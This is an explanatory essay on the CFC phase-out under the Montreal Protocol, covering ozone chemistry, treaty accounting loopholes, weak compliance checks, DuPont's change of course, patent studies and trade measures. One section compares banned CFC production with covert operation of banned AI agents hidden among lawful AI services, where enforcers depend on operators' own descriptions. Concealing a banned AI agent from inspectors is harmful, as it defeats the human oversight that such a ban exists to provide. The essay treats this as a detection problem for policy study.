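# The CFC phase-out, CFC smuggling and the detection of illegal CFC-11, with lessons for detecting covert AI agents

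## What does the Montreal Protocol ban, and how does it check compliance?

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is the treaty that ended the manufacture of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments signed it on 16 September 1987, and every member state of the United Nations has since ratified it. Lawful production of CFCs for ordinary uses had stopped worldwide by 2010. But smugglers ran a black market in the 1990s, and in 2018 and 2019 scientists reported from air measurements that new CFC-11 was escaping, much of it from eastern China. This history is relevant to a ban on general-purpose AI agents, which would also outlaw something profitable and easy to hide.

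### CFCs and the ozone layer

Almost all refrigerators and air conditioners once ran on CFCs. Manufacturers also used them to push the contents out of spray cans, to clean electronic parts, and to fill plastic foam with small gas bubbles so that it insulates. CFC-11 was used mainly in foam, and CFC-12, often sold under the brand name Freon, mainly in refrigerators and car air conditioners.

These gases sold well partly because they hardly react with anything, and for the same reason almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, sets out what happens next in its 2022 guide to ozone science. Leaked gas builds up near the ground, since rain does not wash it out. Slow air motions carry it up to the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the world's ozone. Ultraviolet light from the sun is strong enough there to break the molecules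 apart and release their chlorine. In the simplest version of the chemistry, a chlorine atom (Cl) pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule (O₃) and then loses it to a loose oxygen atom (O):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom destroys many thousands of ozone molecules before air carries it back down and rain removes it. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and harms crops.

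A gas's atmospheric lifetime is the average time it stays in the air before it is destroyed. It is 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12. The decay is exponential, so if 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 escape today, roughly 370 tonnes will still be in the air after 52 years and 135 tonnes after 104 years.

CFCs last long enough for winds to mix them through the whole lower atmosphere, wherever they were released. The worst ozone loss happens over Antarctica, where hardly anyone has ever made or used them. A country that makes another thousand tonnes therefore keeps all the profit but shares the damage with everyone else. If it gave up CFCs by itself, it would pay the full cost and get only a small part of the benefit.

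Scientists measure the gas in the air in parts per trillion (ppt), or molecules of the gas per trillion molecules of air. Chlorine entering the stratosphere peaked at 3,660 ppt in 1993 and had fallen to 3,240 ppt by 2020. Yearly emissions are measured in gigagrams (Gg), or thousands of tonnes. According to NOAA's guide, CFC-11 emissions were an estimated 36 to 58 Gg in 2020, ten years after the worldwide ban.

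### The timetable

The 1987 text went no further than halving CFC production and use, in steps that ran to the end of the 1990s. Governments tightened it in 1990 and again in 1992. The limits for developed countries now stand in *Article 2A* in the Ozone Secretariat's edition (the Secretariat is the small United Nations office that administers the treaty):

| From | Limit on a developed country's production and consumption | Extra production allowed for developing countries' needs |
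|---|---|---|
| mid-1989 | 100% of the 1986 level | 10% of 1986 production |
| 1994 | 25% of the 1986 level | 10% of 1986 production |
| 1996 | zero | average yearly output for this purpose in 1995–97 |
| 2003 | zero | 80% of that average |
| 2005 | zero | 50% of that average |
| 2007 | zero | 15% of that average |
| 2010 | zero | zero |

Developing countries, which the treaty calls Article 5 parties, had a ten-year grace period before the controls applied to them, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Their production and consumption had to reach zero by 2010. For the fourteen years before that deadline, newly made CFC-12 could be legal in one country and banned in another, and a European or American plant could lawfully make CFCs that nobody in its own country was allowed to buy new.

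### What the treaty counts

The Protocol sets no cap on how much CFC people use or how much leaks. It caps production and consumption, both in tonnes per year, and it gives each word a particular meaning. *Article 1*, as the Ozone Secretariat publishes it, defines consumption as "production plus imports minus exports". Production is itself a net figure. A country starts from the amount its factories made, then takes off whatever it destroyed by an approved method and whatever went entirely into making other chemicals. (Where a limit covers several chemicals at once, the treaty weights each tonne by how much ozone it can destroy. With one chemical, plain tonnes will do.)

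Suppose a country's factories make 1,000 tonnes of a CFC in a year, turn 300 tonnes of it into another chemical and burn 50 tonnes in an approved incinerator. Counted production is 1,000 − 300 − 50 = 650 tonnes. If the country imports 200 tonnes and exports 400, its consumption is 650 + 200 − 400 = 450 tonnes. Those 450 tonnes count as consumed even if they are all still in a warehouse on 31 December.

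If a secret plant makes a further 100 tonnes and sells them to local foam factories, true consumption is 550 tonnes. The reported 450 still adds up, because nobody entered the extra 100 under production, imports or exports. Checking the arithmetic can therefore reveal careless mistakes in a report, but not a factory that was left out of it.

Under the Ozone Secretariat's reporting instructions, countries leave out chemicals inside finished goods so that no country counts the same gas twice. They therefore report CFC-12 that crosses a border in a cylinder, but not CFC-12 in a car's air conditioner.

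### Production, bank and emission

Specialists use the term "bank" for gas that has been made but has not yet escaped. The bank is in foam, equipment and stockpiles, and it is why emissions continued after production ended.

Suppose that in 2000 a factory in a developing country, where this was still legal, made a batch of insulation panels containing one kilogram of CFC-11. That kilogram counted as production once, in the year the CFC-11 was made. If the panels lose 2% of their remaining gas each year (an invented round figure), they still hold about 590 grams in 2026 and leak about 12 grams during that year, without anyone breaking a rule. Panels like these are still in walls and roofs. *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (Axios, 2025) quoted a NASA and NOAA report that the banned chemicals persist "in old products like building insulation and in landfills".

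Because the bank still leaks CFC-11, emissions after 2010 could not by themselves prove a crime. Scientists could expect a slow decline, with emissions coming "almost entirely" from banks (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026), and they had to judge measurements against that expectation. Nobody knows the size of the bank or its leak rate very precisely. The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) concluded that uncertainty about banks and gaps in the monitoring network made it impossible to tell whether all the unexpected CFC-11 emissions had stopped.

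### What stays legal

The Protocol let owners keep running refrigerators and other equipment that contained CFCs, and mechanics could keep refilling them, so demand for the gas outlasted the lawful supply of new gas. A cylinder of CFC-12 in a workshop was therefore not evidence of a violation. An air sample can't show whether the gas was made illegally either, because a molecule from a 1985 refrigerator is identical to one from an illegal batch made last month.

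Recycled gas is legal too. Article 1 does not count it as production, and according to a note by the Global Atmosphere Division on the treaty changes of 1992, trade in recycled and used substances does not count towards consumption either. The Ozone Secretariat's instructions define "used" as recovered from machinery, equipment or containers, and "new" as freshly made. But properly cleaned used CFC-12 is the same substance as new CFC-12, so a customs officer has mostly the paperwork to go on. A seller who labels a cylinder of new gas "used" keeps it out of the capped figures. The reporting rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 7* require separate figures for trade in recycled halons (fire-extinguishing gases) and recycled HCFCs (milder substitutes for CFCs), but not for trade in recycled CFCs.

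The largest exemption is for feedstock, a chemical that a factory uses up in making another chemical. Carbon tetrachloride, an ozone-destroying substance that the treaty also controls, was the feedstock for both CFC-11 and CFC-12. According to Reimann and colleagues, the exemption assumed that only 0.5% of feedstock would escape and that feedstock production would shrink. Production grew instead, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) gives a total of 2.16 million tonnes for 2024 across all controlled substances. The exemption is attractive to cheats because a feedstock plant has a lawful reason to own the reactors, employ the chemists and send out tankers, and a tonne diverted to another buyer looks legitimate until it turns up in the wrong place. Leaks from lawful feedstock also add to background emissions, which can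 make an illegal source harder to detect.

Governments can also agree to let a country make a limited amount of new CFC for uses they consider essential, the best known of which was asthma inhalers. The quantities were small compared with the earlier trade, but because of these exemptions, newly made CFC in a developed country after 1996 was not automatically illegal. An inspector had to find out who had ordered it and for what use.

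Feedstock use looks like the largest remaining loophole because it keeps large chemical plants operating indefinitely, while old equipment wears out and stocks of recycled gas run down.

### Who checks

Under Article 7, each government reports its own figures for production, feedstock, destruction, imports and exports to the Ozone Secretariat within nine months of the end of the year. The Secretariat's questionnaire includes a yes-or-no question on whether the country produced CFCs or other controlled substances that year. A government that ticks "No" skips the production form.

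The treaty relies on an Implementation Committee of ten countries, which normally meets twice a year, and has no standing inspectors. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) sets out the procedure for suspected breaches. A country with doubts about another's compliance can write to the Secretariat with supporting information, and the accused government then has three months to reply, or longer if the case requires it. The Secretariat can also raise questions itself, and a government can report itself if it has tried in good faith to comply and failed. The committee may gather information on a country's territory only "upon the invitation of the Party concerned", and it aims for "an amicable solution". This procedure suits countries that have fallen behind, but it does very little to help the committee deal with a government that lies or whose officials do not know what a factory in their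 country is making.

According to the committee's July 2026 report, 197 parties had submitted their figures for 2024 and only Armenia had not. Eritrea, Mozambique, Namibia, Sri Lanka, Uganda and Zambia had appeared to exceed their limits, and each then submitted corrected data. Eight governments had left cells blank in their forms, and when the Secretariat asked, all eight said they had meant zero. There is no reason to think any of these answers was false, but the committee would have had little to check a false answer against.

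In 2025 the parties imposed their toughest penalty so far, suspending North Korea's trade in HCFCs. They had never imposed that kind of penalty before. The evidence was North Korea's own data, which showed production and consumption above the agreed limits in 2021, 2023 and 2024. A government that had reported falsely low figures might well have avoided the penalty.

Trade offers one independent check, because one country's exports should match another's imports. For 2024, exporters named the destination for 99% of what they shipped, but importers named the source for only 72% of what they received. Even if exports and imports matched perfectly, this check would miss gas made, sold and used within a single country. Countries must also license imports and exports. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) objects that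 they need only report that a licensing system exists, with no outside review of whether it works. The briefing cites a Secretariat review of 100 such systems, which found that only 29 issued a licence for each shipment. EIA campaigns for stricter rules, but the counts are the Secretariat's.

Governments know about these weaknesses but have not agreed what to do about them. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they negotiated over better licensing, better data and measures against illegal trade. According to the Ozone Secretariat's summary, they could not agree on a decision, even about tools that countries could use voluntarily, and postponed the matter until 2027.

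### The parallel with AI agents

An AI agent here means an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools with little supervision. For example, someone tells it to find customers for a business, and it spends days searching, writing emails and buying advertisements. An AI service does one bounded task, such as translating a contract or flagging tumours on a scan, and has no open-ended goals of its own. If states banned general AI agents and left AI services legal, some firms would still want the agents because they would be worth money. Covert use, which means running a banned system (or making a banned product) while hiding it from those who check, would go on next to a large lawful trade. The same computers could run both agents and services, much as the same plant can make a chemical for feedstock or for sale. An enforcer who found a building full of busy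 processors would be in roughly the same position as a customs officer who found a cylinder marked "used". What they found might be entirely legal, but they would be relying on a description from someone with a reason to lie.

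## Why did producers give up a profitable chemical?

By the mid-1980s CFCs sold well but earned their makers little. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) put the business at a billion dollars a year, with thin margins on CFC-11 and CFC-12. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) gives figures showing that CFCs brought in 2.2% of 1986 revenue at DuPont, the American company that was the largest producer. DuPont's customers also had little at stake, because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or a circuit board. They could accept giving up CFCs if a substitute worked, but whether one did varied greatly from one use to another.

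### Aerosols and solvents

CFCs were easiest to replace in spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, proposed that CFCs would destroy ozone. American shoppers reacted before their government did, cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half (Sunstein 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFC propellants, and other large brands followed. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFC propellants in non-essential sprays in 1978. Pump sprays, roll-on deodorants and cans that used hydrocarbons (flammable gases such as butane) did the same job. Dugoua describes these switches as "zero-cost" and needing hardly any research.

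European firms kept selling CFC sprays for another decade. After 1987 their suppliers offered them HCFC-22, which depletes ozone less than CFCs and required only small changes to their factories. But *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how a few brands began to advertise "ozone friendly" cans, a claim that HCFCs would have undermined, and the industry switched to hydrocarbons almost at once. Converting a filling plant to hydrocarbons cost more at first, but the propellant was cheaper than HCFCs and did not harm ozone. By the end of the 1980s most European countries were on course to cut CFCs in aerosols by 90% before 1991.

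Electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent, CFC-113, and had long argued that they couldn't do without it. Chemical companies agreed that it would be harder to replace than CFC-11 or CFC-12, and the US military required its suppliers to use CFC solvents. But in 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small firm called Petroferm announced a cleaner made from natural ingredients. Other manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or changed the production process so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell 54%, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992.

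Falkner attributes this speed to the nature of the electronics industry. Firms changed their processes all the time, and the solvent never ended up in the product. The firms also had no close ties to the chemical companies, so didn't wait for them. The environmental manager of one large firm told Maxwell and Briscoe, "We figured we would be better off moving at our own pace."

### Foams and refrigeration

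Foam was a mixed case. Packaging foam changed quickly: in 1988 the US Food and Drug Administration approved HCFC-22 for fast-food containers and grocery packaging. Insulating foam was more demanding, since the gas stays in the bubbles and does part of the insulating. Manufacturers turned mainly to HCFCs, above all HCFC-141b, which evaporates under much the same conditions as CFC-11 and so needed few changes to equipment. Nobody had sold it for this purpose before, though, and firms first had to work out how to make it cheaply and whether it was toxic. (Some foam makers later went back to CFC-11.)

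Refrigeration and air conditioning came last. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals was still rising after the treaty, from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Engineers design a cooling system around the boiling point and pressure of one refrigerant, so a new refrigerant can require a new compressor. Chemists therefore looked for molecules as close to the old ones as possible. CFC-12 has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine and so does not deplete ozone. Car makers and most refrigerator makers settled on a related chemical, HFC-134a. In 1988 the industry did not expect commercial quantities before 1993, but a year later DuPont announced that it would start selling HFC-134a by the end of 1990.

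DuPont expected the new chemicals to sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Even so, they would add little to the cost of a new refrigerator. If a $600 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFC-12, a refrigerant at ten times the price adds $9, or 1.5%. People who already owned equipment designed for CFCs, such as drivers of older cars, had more reason to object.

These replacements also did harm. HCFCs still destroy some ozone, and scientists warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22 might soon be unacceptable. Industry and officials largely ignored the warnings because they wanted a replacement on the market quickly. In 1990 the US Congress legislated an eventual ban on HCFC-22. HFCs don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to cut them too.

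Hydrocarbons avoided both problems, at least in household refrigerators. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators that ran on them. The big German manufacturers first campaigned against the idea and then adopted it, and by 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German household market. American safety rules on flammable gases effectively kept these systems out of the United States. Large commercial systems everywhere continued to use HCFCs and HFCs. Falkner thinks the close relationship between refrigerator makers and their chemical suppliers had as much to do with this as any technical barrier, and the German case supports him.

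### DuPont's change of course

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. In a 1975 newspaper advertisement, it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs harmed health by depleting ozone. Meanwhile it asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research and warned that CFC-related industries employed 200,000 Americans. *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace account, reports that in July 1975 a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale".

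The loss of the American aerosol market left the industry with too many factories. CFC prices, after inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. European companies could still sell CFCs for spray cans, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that US producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American ban. DuPont spent some $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s but gave up around 1981. The new Reagan administration had little interest in regulation, and in 1982 and 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences weakened the case for it by lowering its forecast of ozone loss. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), as Dugoua reports it, gives the commercial reason: manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs were on sale.

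British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran atmospheric models using much the same assumptions as a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report. They found that growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September DuPont announced its support for an international limit on CFC production. It still opposed a rapid phase-out and wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while EPA wanted ten.

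On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists set up by the US space agency NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the only industry scientist on the panel. He and Steed recommended cutting back production, and in less than a week DuPont's senior managers agreed to end it. By 1991 the company was urging EPA to bring the deadline forward. Hoechst, Germany's largest producer, followed DuPont's lead on a phase-out and in 1994 became the first chemical company to stop making CFCs.

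### Science, profit, regulation or reputation?

DuPont's executives gave science as their reason. One of them told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt this explanation because they think the company had already made the real choice in 1986, when scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole. Falkner adds that the panel's report did not call for any particular policy, and that most of the industries that used CFCs kept defending the weaker 1987 limits after it came out.

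The European producers are the best evidence that science alone was not enough to make companies give up CFCs. They had access to the same papers as DuPont, yet France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended, and Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) had influence with the British government while it resisted controls. Unlike DuPont, they still had an aerosol business to lose. Science does explain the timing of the 1988 announcement, because the panel released its findings that March and nothing in the CFC market had changed.

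Maxwell and Briscoe treat profit as the most important reason. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had become bulk commodities that DuPont sold to large customers at heavy discounts. The substitutes would be speciality chemicals, and each would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which would keep small competitors out. But customers would only pay for them if governments removed the cheaper CFCs from the market. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, later explained this logic to MIT Sloan Management Review in *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, saying that chemical companies like his "make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

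A stronger version of this story is that DuPont already had patented substitutes and wanted a ban so that it could sell them. European producers suspected this at the time. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that the expiry of old patents had no influence on the decision, but one would expect them to say that whether or not it was true. The patent records, discussed below, give better reason to doubt the story. And if DuPont was counting on a captive market, it miscalculated. Electronics firms stopped buying the CFCs that made up the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress restricted the HCFCs that DuPont had planned to sell, and its tax on CFCs took some of the gain from higher prices as they became scarce. We can't tell from this what managers hoped for in 1986, but supporting a ban was a gamble for them.

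Fear of American regulation fits the events of 1986 best. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and Kevin Fay, who ran the industry's lobby group, believed that strict national rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont had already lost part of its market to European producers after a ban on aerosol propellants that applied only in the United States. A treaty would bind ICI and Atochem too, and DuPont's support depended on assurances that the terms would not favour them. Fear of regulation also explains, better than profit does, why the company wanted an *international* limit and was content with a weak one. There is little reason to give much weight to fear of lawsuits, because Maxwell and Briscoe, who drew on the recollections of DuPont officials, mention no liability claims over CFCs.

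Reputation probably mattered most in how producers announced their decision. A DuPont vice-president argued in 1988 that other producers would withdraw publicly if DuPont didn't, and he wanted the company to have the credit. At Hoechst, CFCs were only 0.5% of annual turnover, around 200 million marks, and managers saw no reason to attract bad publicity for so little. Still, they made their decision before Greenpeace activists climbed the cranes at the company's Frankfurt plant in the summer of 1989. A company can also improve its reputation with a press release at little cost, so it seems unlikely that DuPont spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989 for reputation alone.

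Most likely, the threat of regulation led DuPont to change its position in 1986, the prospect of a better business made the change attractive, and new findings in 1988 brought forward the end of its CFC production. These decisions were easier because CFCs made up a small share of its sales. A company that depended on CFCs might have kept fighting regulation despite the same evidence.

### Did the treaty produce the substitutes?

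Accounts of the Montreal Protocol disagree about whether producers began to move away from CFCs before the treaty or because of it. Sunstein holds that American manufacturers had already begun to switch, so the treaty required little of them. If so, it mostly confirmed a change that was coming anyway. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, believed that the treaty pushed industry in directions that had seemed impossible two years earlier.

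Dugoua tested this with patents. She took 14 molecules that experts of the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs and searched for their names in US patents and in scientific articles. For comparison she used chemicals that American law lists as hazardous air pollutants, a group that includes benzene and formaldehyde. These have broadly similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. From that list she picked the 28 whose patent counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. The estimate is then a difference between two differences:

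effect = (substitutes after − substitutes before) − (pollutants after − pollutants before)

Subtracting the change in the comparison chemicals removes the effect of anything that raised patenting across the whole chemical industry. Before the treaty, an average substitute appeared in 5.4 new patent applications a year. After the treaty, from 1988 to 1992, its yearly count rose by about 21 more than the comparison chemicals' did, an increase of nearly 400%.

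That figure probably overstates the number of new inventions, because many patents name several substitutes and the method counts each of those patents once per substitute. Dugoua's other method treats all 14 substitutes as a single chemical, so it counts every patent once. It uses a technique called synthetic control, which compares the substitutes with a weighted blend of pollutants chosen to match their patent counts before 1985.

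| Method | Extra patents, 1988–92 | Extra articles, 1988–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Each substitute separately | 21 a year per substitute (about 400%) | 13 a year per substitute (about 580%) |
| All 14 as one | 84 a year in total (about 135%) | 49 a year in total (about 177%) |

Even the lower estimate means that patenting more than doubled.

The study also provides evidence against the suspicion that DuPont had finished products hidden away. In Dugoua's monthly counts, patent applications climb gradually, and the difference from the comparison group becomes statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had been hiding inventions, applications should have jumped within months of the treaty's signing, as each company rushed to patent before a rival did. DuPont and the American firm Allied probably had a head start, since they filed some patents within weeks of the signing that later inventors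 cited heavily, but most of their applications came after 1989. Consumer pressure does not explain the rise either, since it also appears for nearly all of the six substitutes that had only industrial uses.

A harder problem for the study is that other important events happened around the same time as the treaty. The Ozone Trends Panel reported six months after the signing, DuPont announced its phase-out days later, and Congress passed its own law in 1990. These events affected the substitutes but not the comparison chemicals, so the subtraction can't remove their effects. Dugoua says her estimate includes the effects of the treaty's later amendments and the national laws that carried it out. It also includes the effect of the new science. And DuPont had restarted its research in 1986, before there was a treaty, although perhaps because its managers expected one. The patents are good evidence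 that the substitutes weren't ready in 1987, but weaker evidence that the treaty, rather than the other events of 1988, made firms finish them.

Falkner disputes the view that governments forced industry to develop new technology. The treaty set the same limits on CFCs regardless of use, yet electronics firms moved quickly to replace them while refrigerator makers delayed. Firms' choices in turn influenced what governments would agree to next. European ministers could accept tougher limits in 1990 partly because aerosol makers had already shown they could meet them.

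This objection fits Dugoua's own conclusion fairly well. She starts from a model by the economist Scott Barrett, in which countries sign effective agreements only when cutting pollution is cheap. To use invented figures, suppose that each tonne of CFCs a country cuts is worth $4 to it, and that the first half of its CFCs costs $3 a tonne to replace and the second half $10. The country will agree to a 50% cut but refuse a ban. If firms then learn enough from replacing the first half to bring the cost of the second half down to $3.50 a tonne, the country will sign a ban at the next meeting. Governments did something like this when they agreed in 1987 to halve CFCs and in 1990 to end them.

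Chemists had known many of the CFC substitutes since the 1930s, which made the modest first treaty possible. The total ban depended on turning these molecules into products that a car maker could buy. Firms did most of the research for this after 1986, when they had reason to think that CFCs would become scarce.

### Forecast and actual costs

Within the Reagan administration in 1987, EPA wanted strong controls on CFCs and the White House budget office did not. Sunstein credits a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers with settling the argument. The council found that the monetary value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, using either EPA's or industry's cost estimate. Both EPA and the council forecast that ozone depletion would cause more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165, an average of about 28,000 a year.

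Most of those deaths lay far in the future, so the result depended on the discount rate, the percentage by which economists mark down a benefit for each year of delay. A benefit worth $100 a century from now counts as about $14 today at a rate of 2% a year, but less than $1 at 5%. The government used a fairly low rate, but the possible harm was so large that, according to an analysis Sunstein quotes, even a rough, informal comparison would have supported regulation.

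Sunstein concludes that the United States would have gained by making the cuts alone. It had used nearly half the world's CFCs in the mid-1970s, and its own share of the benefit was worth more than the cuts would cost it. It had a great deal more to gain if other countries also made cuts.

In May 1986, sixteen months before the treaty, the research organisation RAND substantially overestimated the cost of cutting the use of CFC-11 and CFC-12. For CFC-113, the solvent, its forecast was close and if anything slightly too low. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, found this by comparing the forecasts with the prices buyers later paid. Because the United States limited CFCs with a fixed number of permits, the market price was roughly the cost of doing without one more kilogram. When prices reached $6 to $8 a kilogram, Americans were using 40%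 to 60% less CFC-11 and CFC-12 than the forecast baseline, according to Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*.

EPA's August 1988 estimates erred the other way. Its optimistic scenario put costs too low, although the pessimistic one was about right for the cuts that firms made in 1990 and 1991. Harrington and colleagues report Hammitt's explanation that governments kept moving the deadline earlier, so companies had to cut sooner than EPA had assumed, before the cheaper methods were ready.

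## What did trade measures and payments add?

Substitutes made it affordable to give up CFCs, but they didn't give every government a reason to join the treaty. A country that stayed outside could keep using CFCs, which were cheaper, and might attract factories from countries that had banned them. Governments responded by restricting trade with non-members in the treaty's 1987 text, and in 1990 they agreed to cover developing countries' costs as well.

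### Trade with outsiders

The trade restrictions are in Article 4 of the Protocol. The dates below come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* and from *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| Goods | What members had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs and halons | Ban imports from non-members from January 1990 and exports to them from January 1993 | Both bans took effect |
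| Products containing them, such as refrigerators | Agree on a list, then ban imports of those products from non-members within a year | The list took effect in May 1992, so the ban was due by May 1993 |
| Products made with them but not containing them, such as circuit boards | Decide by January 1994 whether an import ban was feasible | Governments decided it was not |

The export ban initially had a large gap. The 1987 text, available from the Ozone Secretariat, stopped only developing-country members from exporting CFCs to non-members, so a European plant could still supply a country that refused to join. The only discouragement was an accounting rule that, from 1993, stopped countries from subtracting such exports from their consumption. If a country made 1,000 tonnes and sold 100 to a non-member, its counted consumption was 1,000 tonnes rather than 900, which gave exporters a reason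 to persuade their customers to join. Governments extended the export ban to all members in the amendments of 1990 and 1992.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex D* lists the products containing CFCs or halons: vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers (part-made ingredients for plastics such as foam). A family moving abroad could still take its old refrigerator. Governments also planned lists for chemicals they added to the treaty later, including carbon tetrachloride, but never drew them up. By then the main producers had joined, and the chemicals were due to be phased out before a ban on the products could start.

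Products made with CFCs were much harder to police. In the early 1990s they ranged from electronics to flash-frozen food. The treaty's technical panel reported in 1993 that laboratories could sometimes detect traces of CFCs in them, but at great expense. If a factory had used CFC-113 to clean a circuit board, no trace remained. The panel concluded that the cost of testing far outweighed any benefit to the ozone layer. Governments accepted this in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17*, which calls a ban "not feasible" at that stage, and they asked the panel to keep the question under review.

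A country could avoid the restrictions without joining if a meeting of the members found that it was keeping to the treaty's limits and had supplied the data to show it. The Ozone Secretariat's page for *Decision IV/17C* lists a 1992 decision on applying this exemption to Colombia. A member that had not accepted the controls on a particular chemical was treated as a non-member for trade in that chemical. The restrictions mattered less as membership grew. According to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, every country had ratified the Protocol by 2009 and its first four amendments by 2014. The restrictions became relevant again after the 2016 amendment on HFCs, which some members have been slower to ratify.

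World trade rules generally forbid import bans and require a country to treat all its trading partners alike, so a government could have challenged Article 4. The rules make exceptions for measures that protect health or conserve an exhaustible natural resource, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. The exemption for countries outside the treaty that met its limits would have helped defend Article 4, because it tied the restrictions to what a country did about CFCs rather than to whether it had signed. No government had brought a case by 1997, and by then hardly any of the countries that might have brought one were still outside the treaty.

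### When does joining pay?

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that the trade restrictions changed the choice each government faced. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that staying out of the treaty saves a country 10, after subtracting the benefit it would get from its own cuts. Without trade restrictions, it saves 10 whether two or thirty other countries have joined. Every government then prefers to stay out, even if all of them would be better off with everyone in, which is the free-rider problem.

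Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that an outsider loses 1 for each member. The gain from joining is:

gain from joining = (number of members × 1) − 10

A country gains by joining once there are more than 10 members, and each country that joins makes joining more attractive for the next. With 6 members, a country that joins is worse off by 4. With 10, joining makes no difference, and with 15, the country gains 5.

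A cheaper substitute lowers this threshold. If new technology cuts the saving from staying out to 4, a country gains by joining once there are more than 4 members. A payment of 6 to a country that joins has the same effect on its decision, although someone else has to fund it.

This example has two stable outcomes, one where nobody has joined and one where everyone has. No country wants to be the first to join or the first to leave. The treaty therefore has to bring in enough countries at once to pass the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, credit the Protocol's minimum participation rule with doing this. A government could ratify knowing the treaty would not bind it until enough others had ratified.

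The threat must also be credible. Refusing to trade usually hurts both sides, so members might be tempted not to carry it out. Barrett thinks the threat over CFCs was credible because, without the restrictions, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, and members would have lost the business without saving the ozone layer.

Still, the threshold can be much higher if members lose from the trade restrictions too. Suppose there are 31 countries, and a member loses 1 for each outsider it stops trading with. If *n* countries have joined, the next to join gives up its saving of 10 and loses 30 − *n* from ending trade with the countries still outside. If it stays out, it loses *n*. Joining is better only if *n* is greater than 10 + (30 − *n*), so the threshold rises from 10 members to 20. Barrett and Dannenberg study this danger with a similar model in which outsiders can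 retaliate.

They also had people play the game in a laboratory. Making trade depend on contributing to a common good took only one player's vote in one version, and a majority large enough to reach the threshold in the other. Under the majority rule, players linked trade to contributions less often, but they were more likely to succeed when they did, and they were better off overall. The Protocol's minimum participation rule resembles the majority version. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work with real people, though the players had far less at stake than a government with a chemical industry.

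Countries also differ in how much they depend on trade. A country with a huge home market might lose only 0.2 for each member if it stays out. Even if all 30 other countries join, it loses 6, which is less than the 10 it saves, so trade restrictions alone will never bring it in. If the others pay it 5 to join, the net saving from staying out falls to 5, and it has a reason to join once there are more than 25 members. China and India were in roughly this position.

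### The Multilateral Fund

China and India had nearly 40% of the world's people but used few CFCs. In 1986 India consumed 2,390 tonnes of CFCs and halons, weighted by how much ozone they destroy, while the United States consumed 364,000. China and India's use was likely to grow as millions of households became able to afford refrigerators. Both governments made clear that they would join the Montreal Protocol only if rich countries provided enough money. India also worried about becoming dependent on foreign technology, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024).

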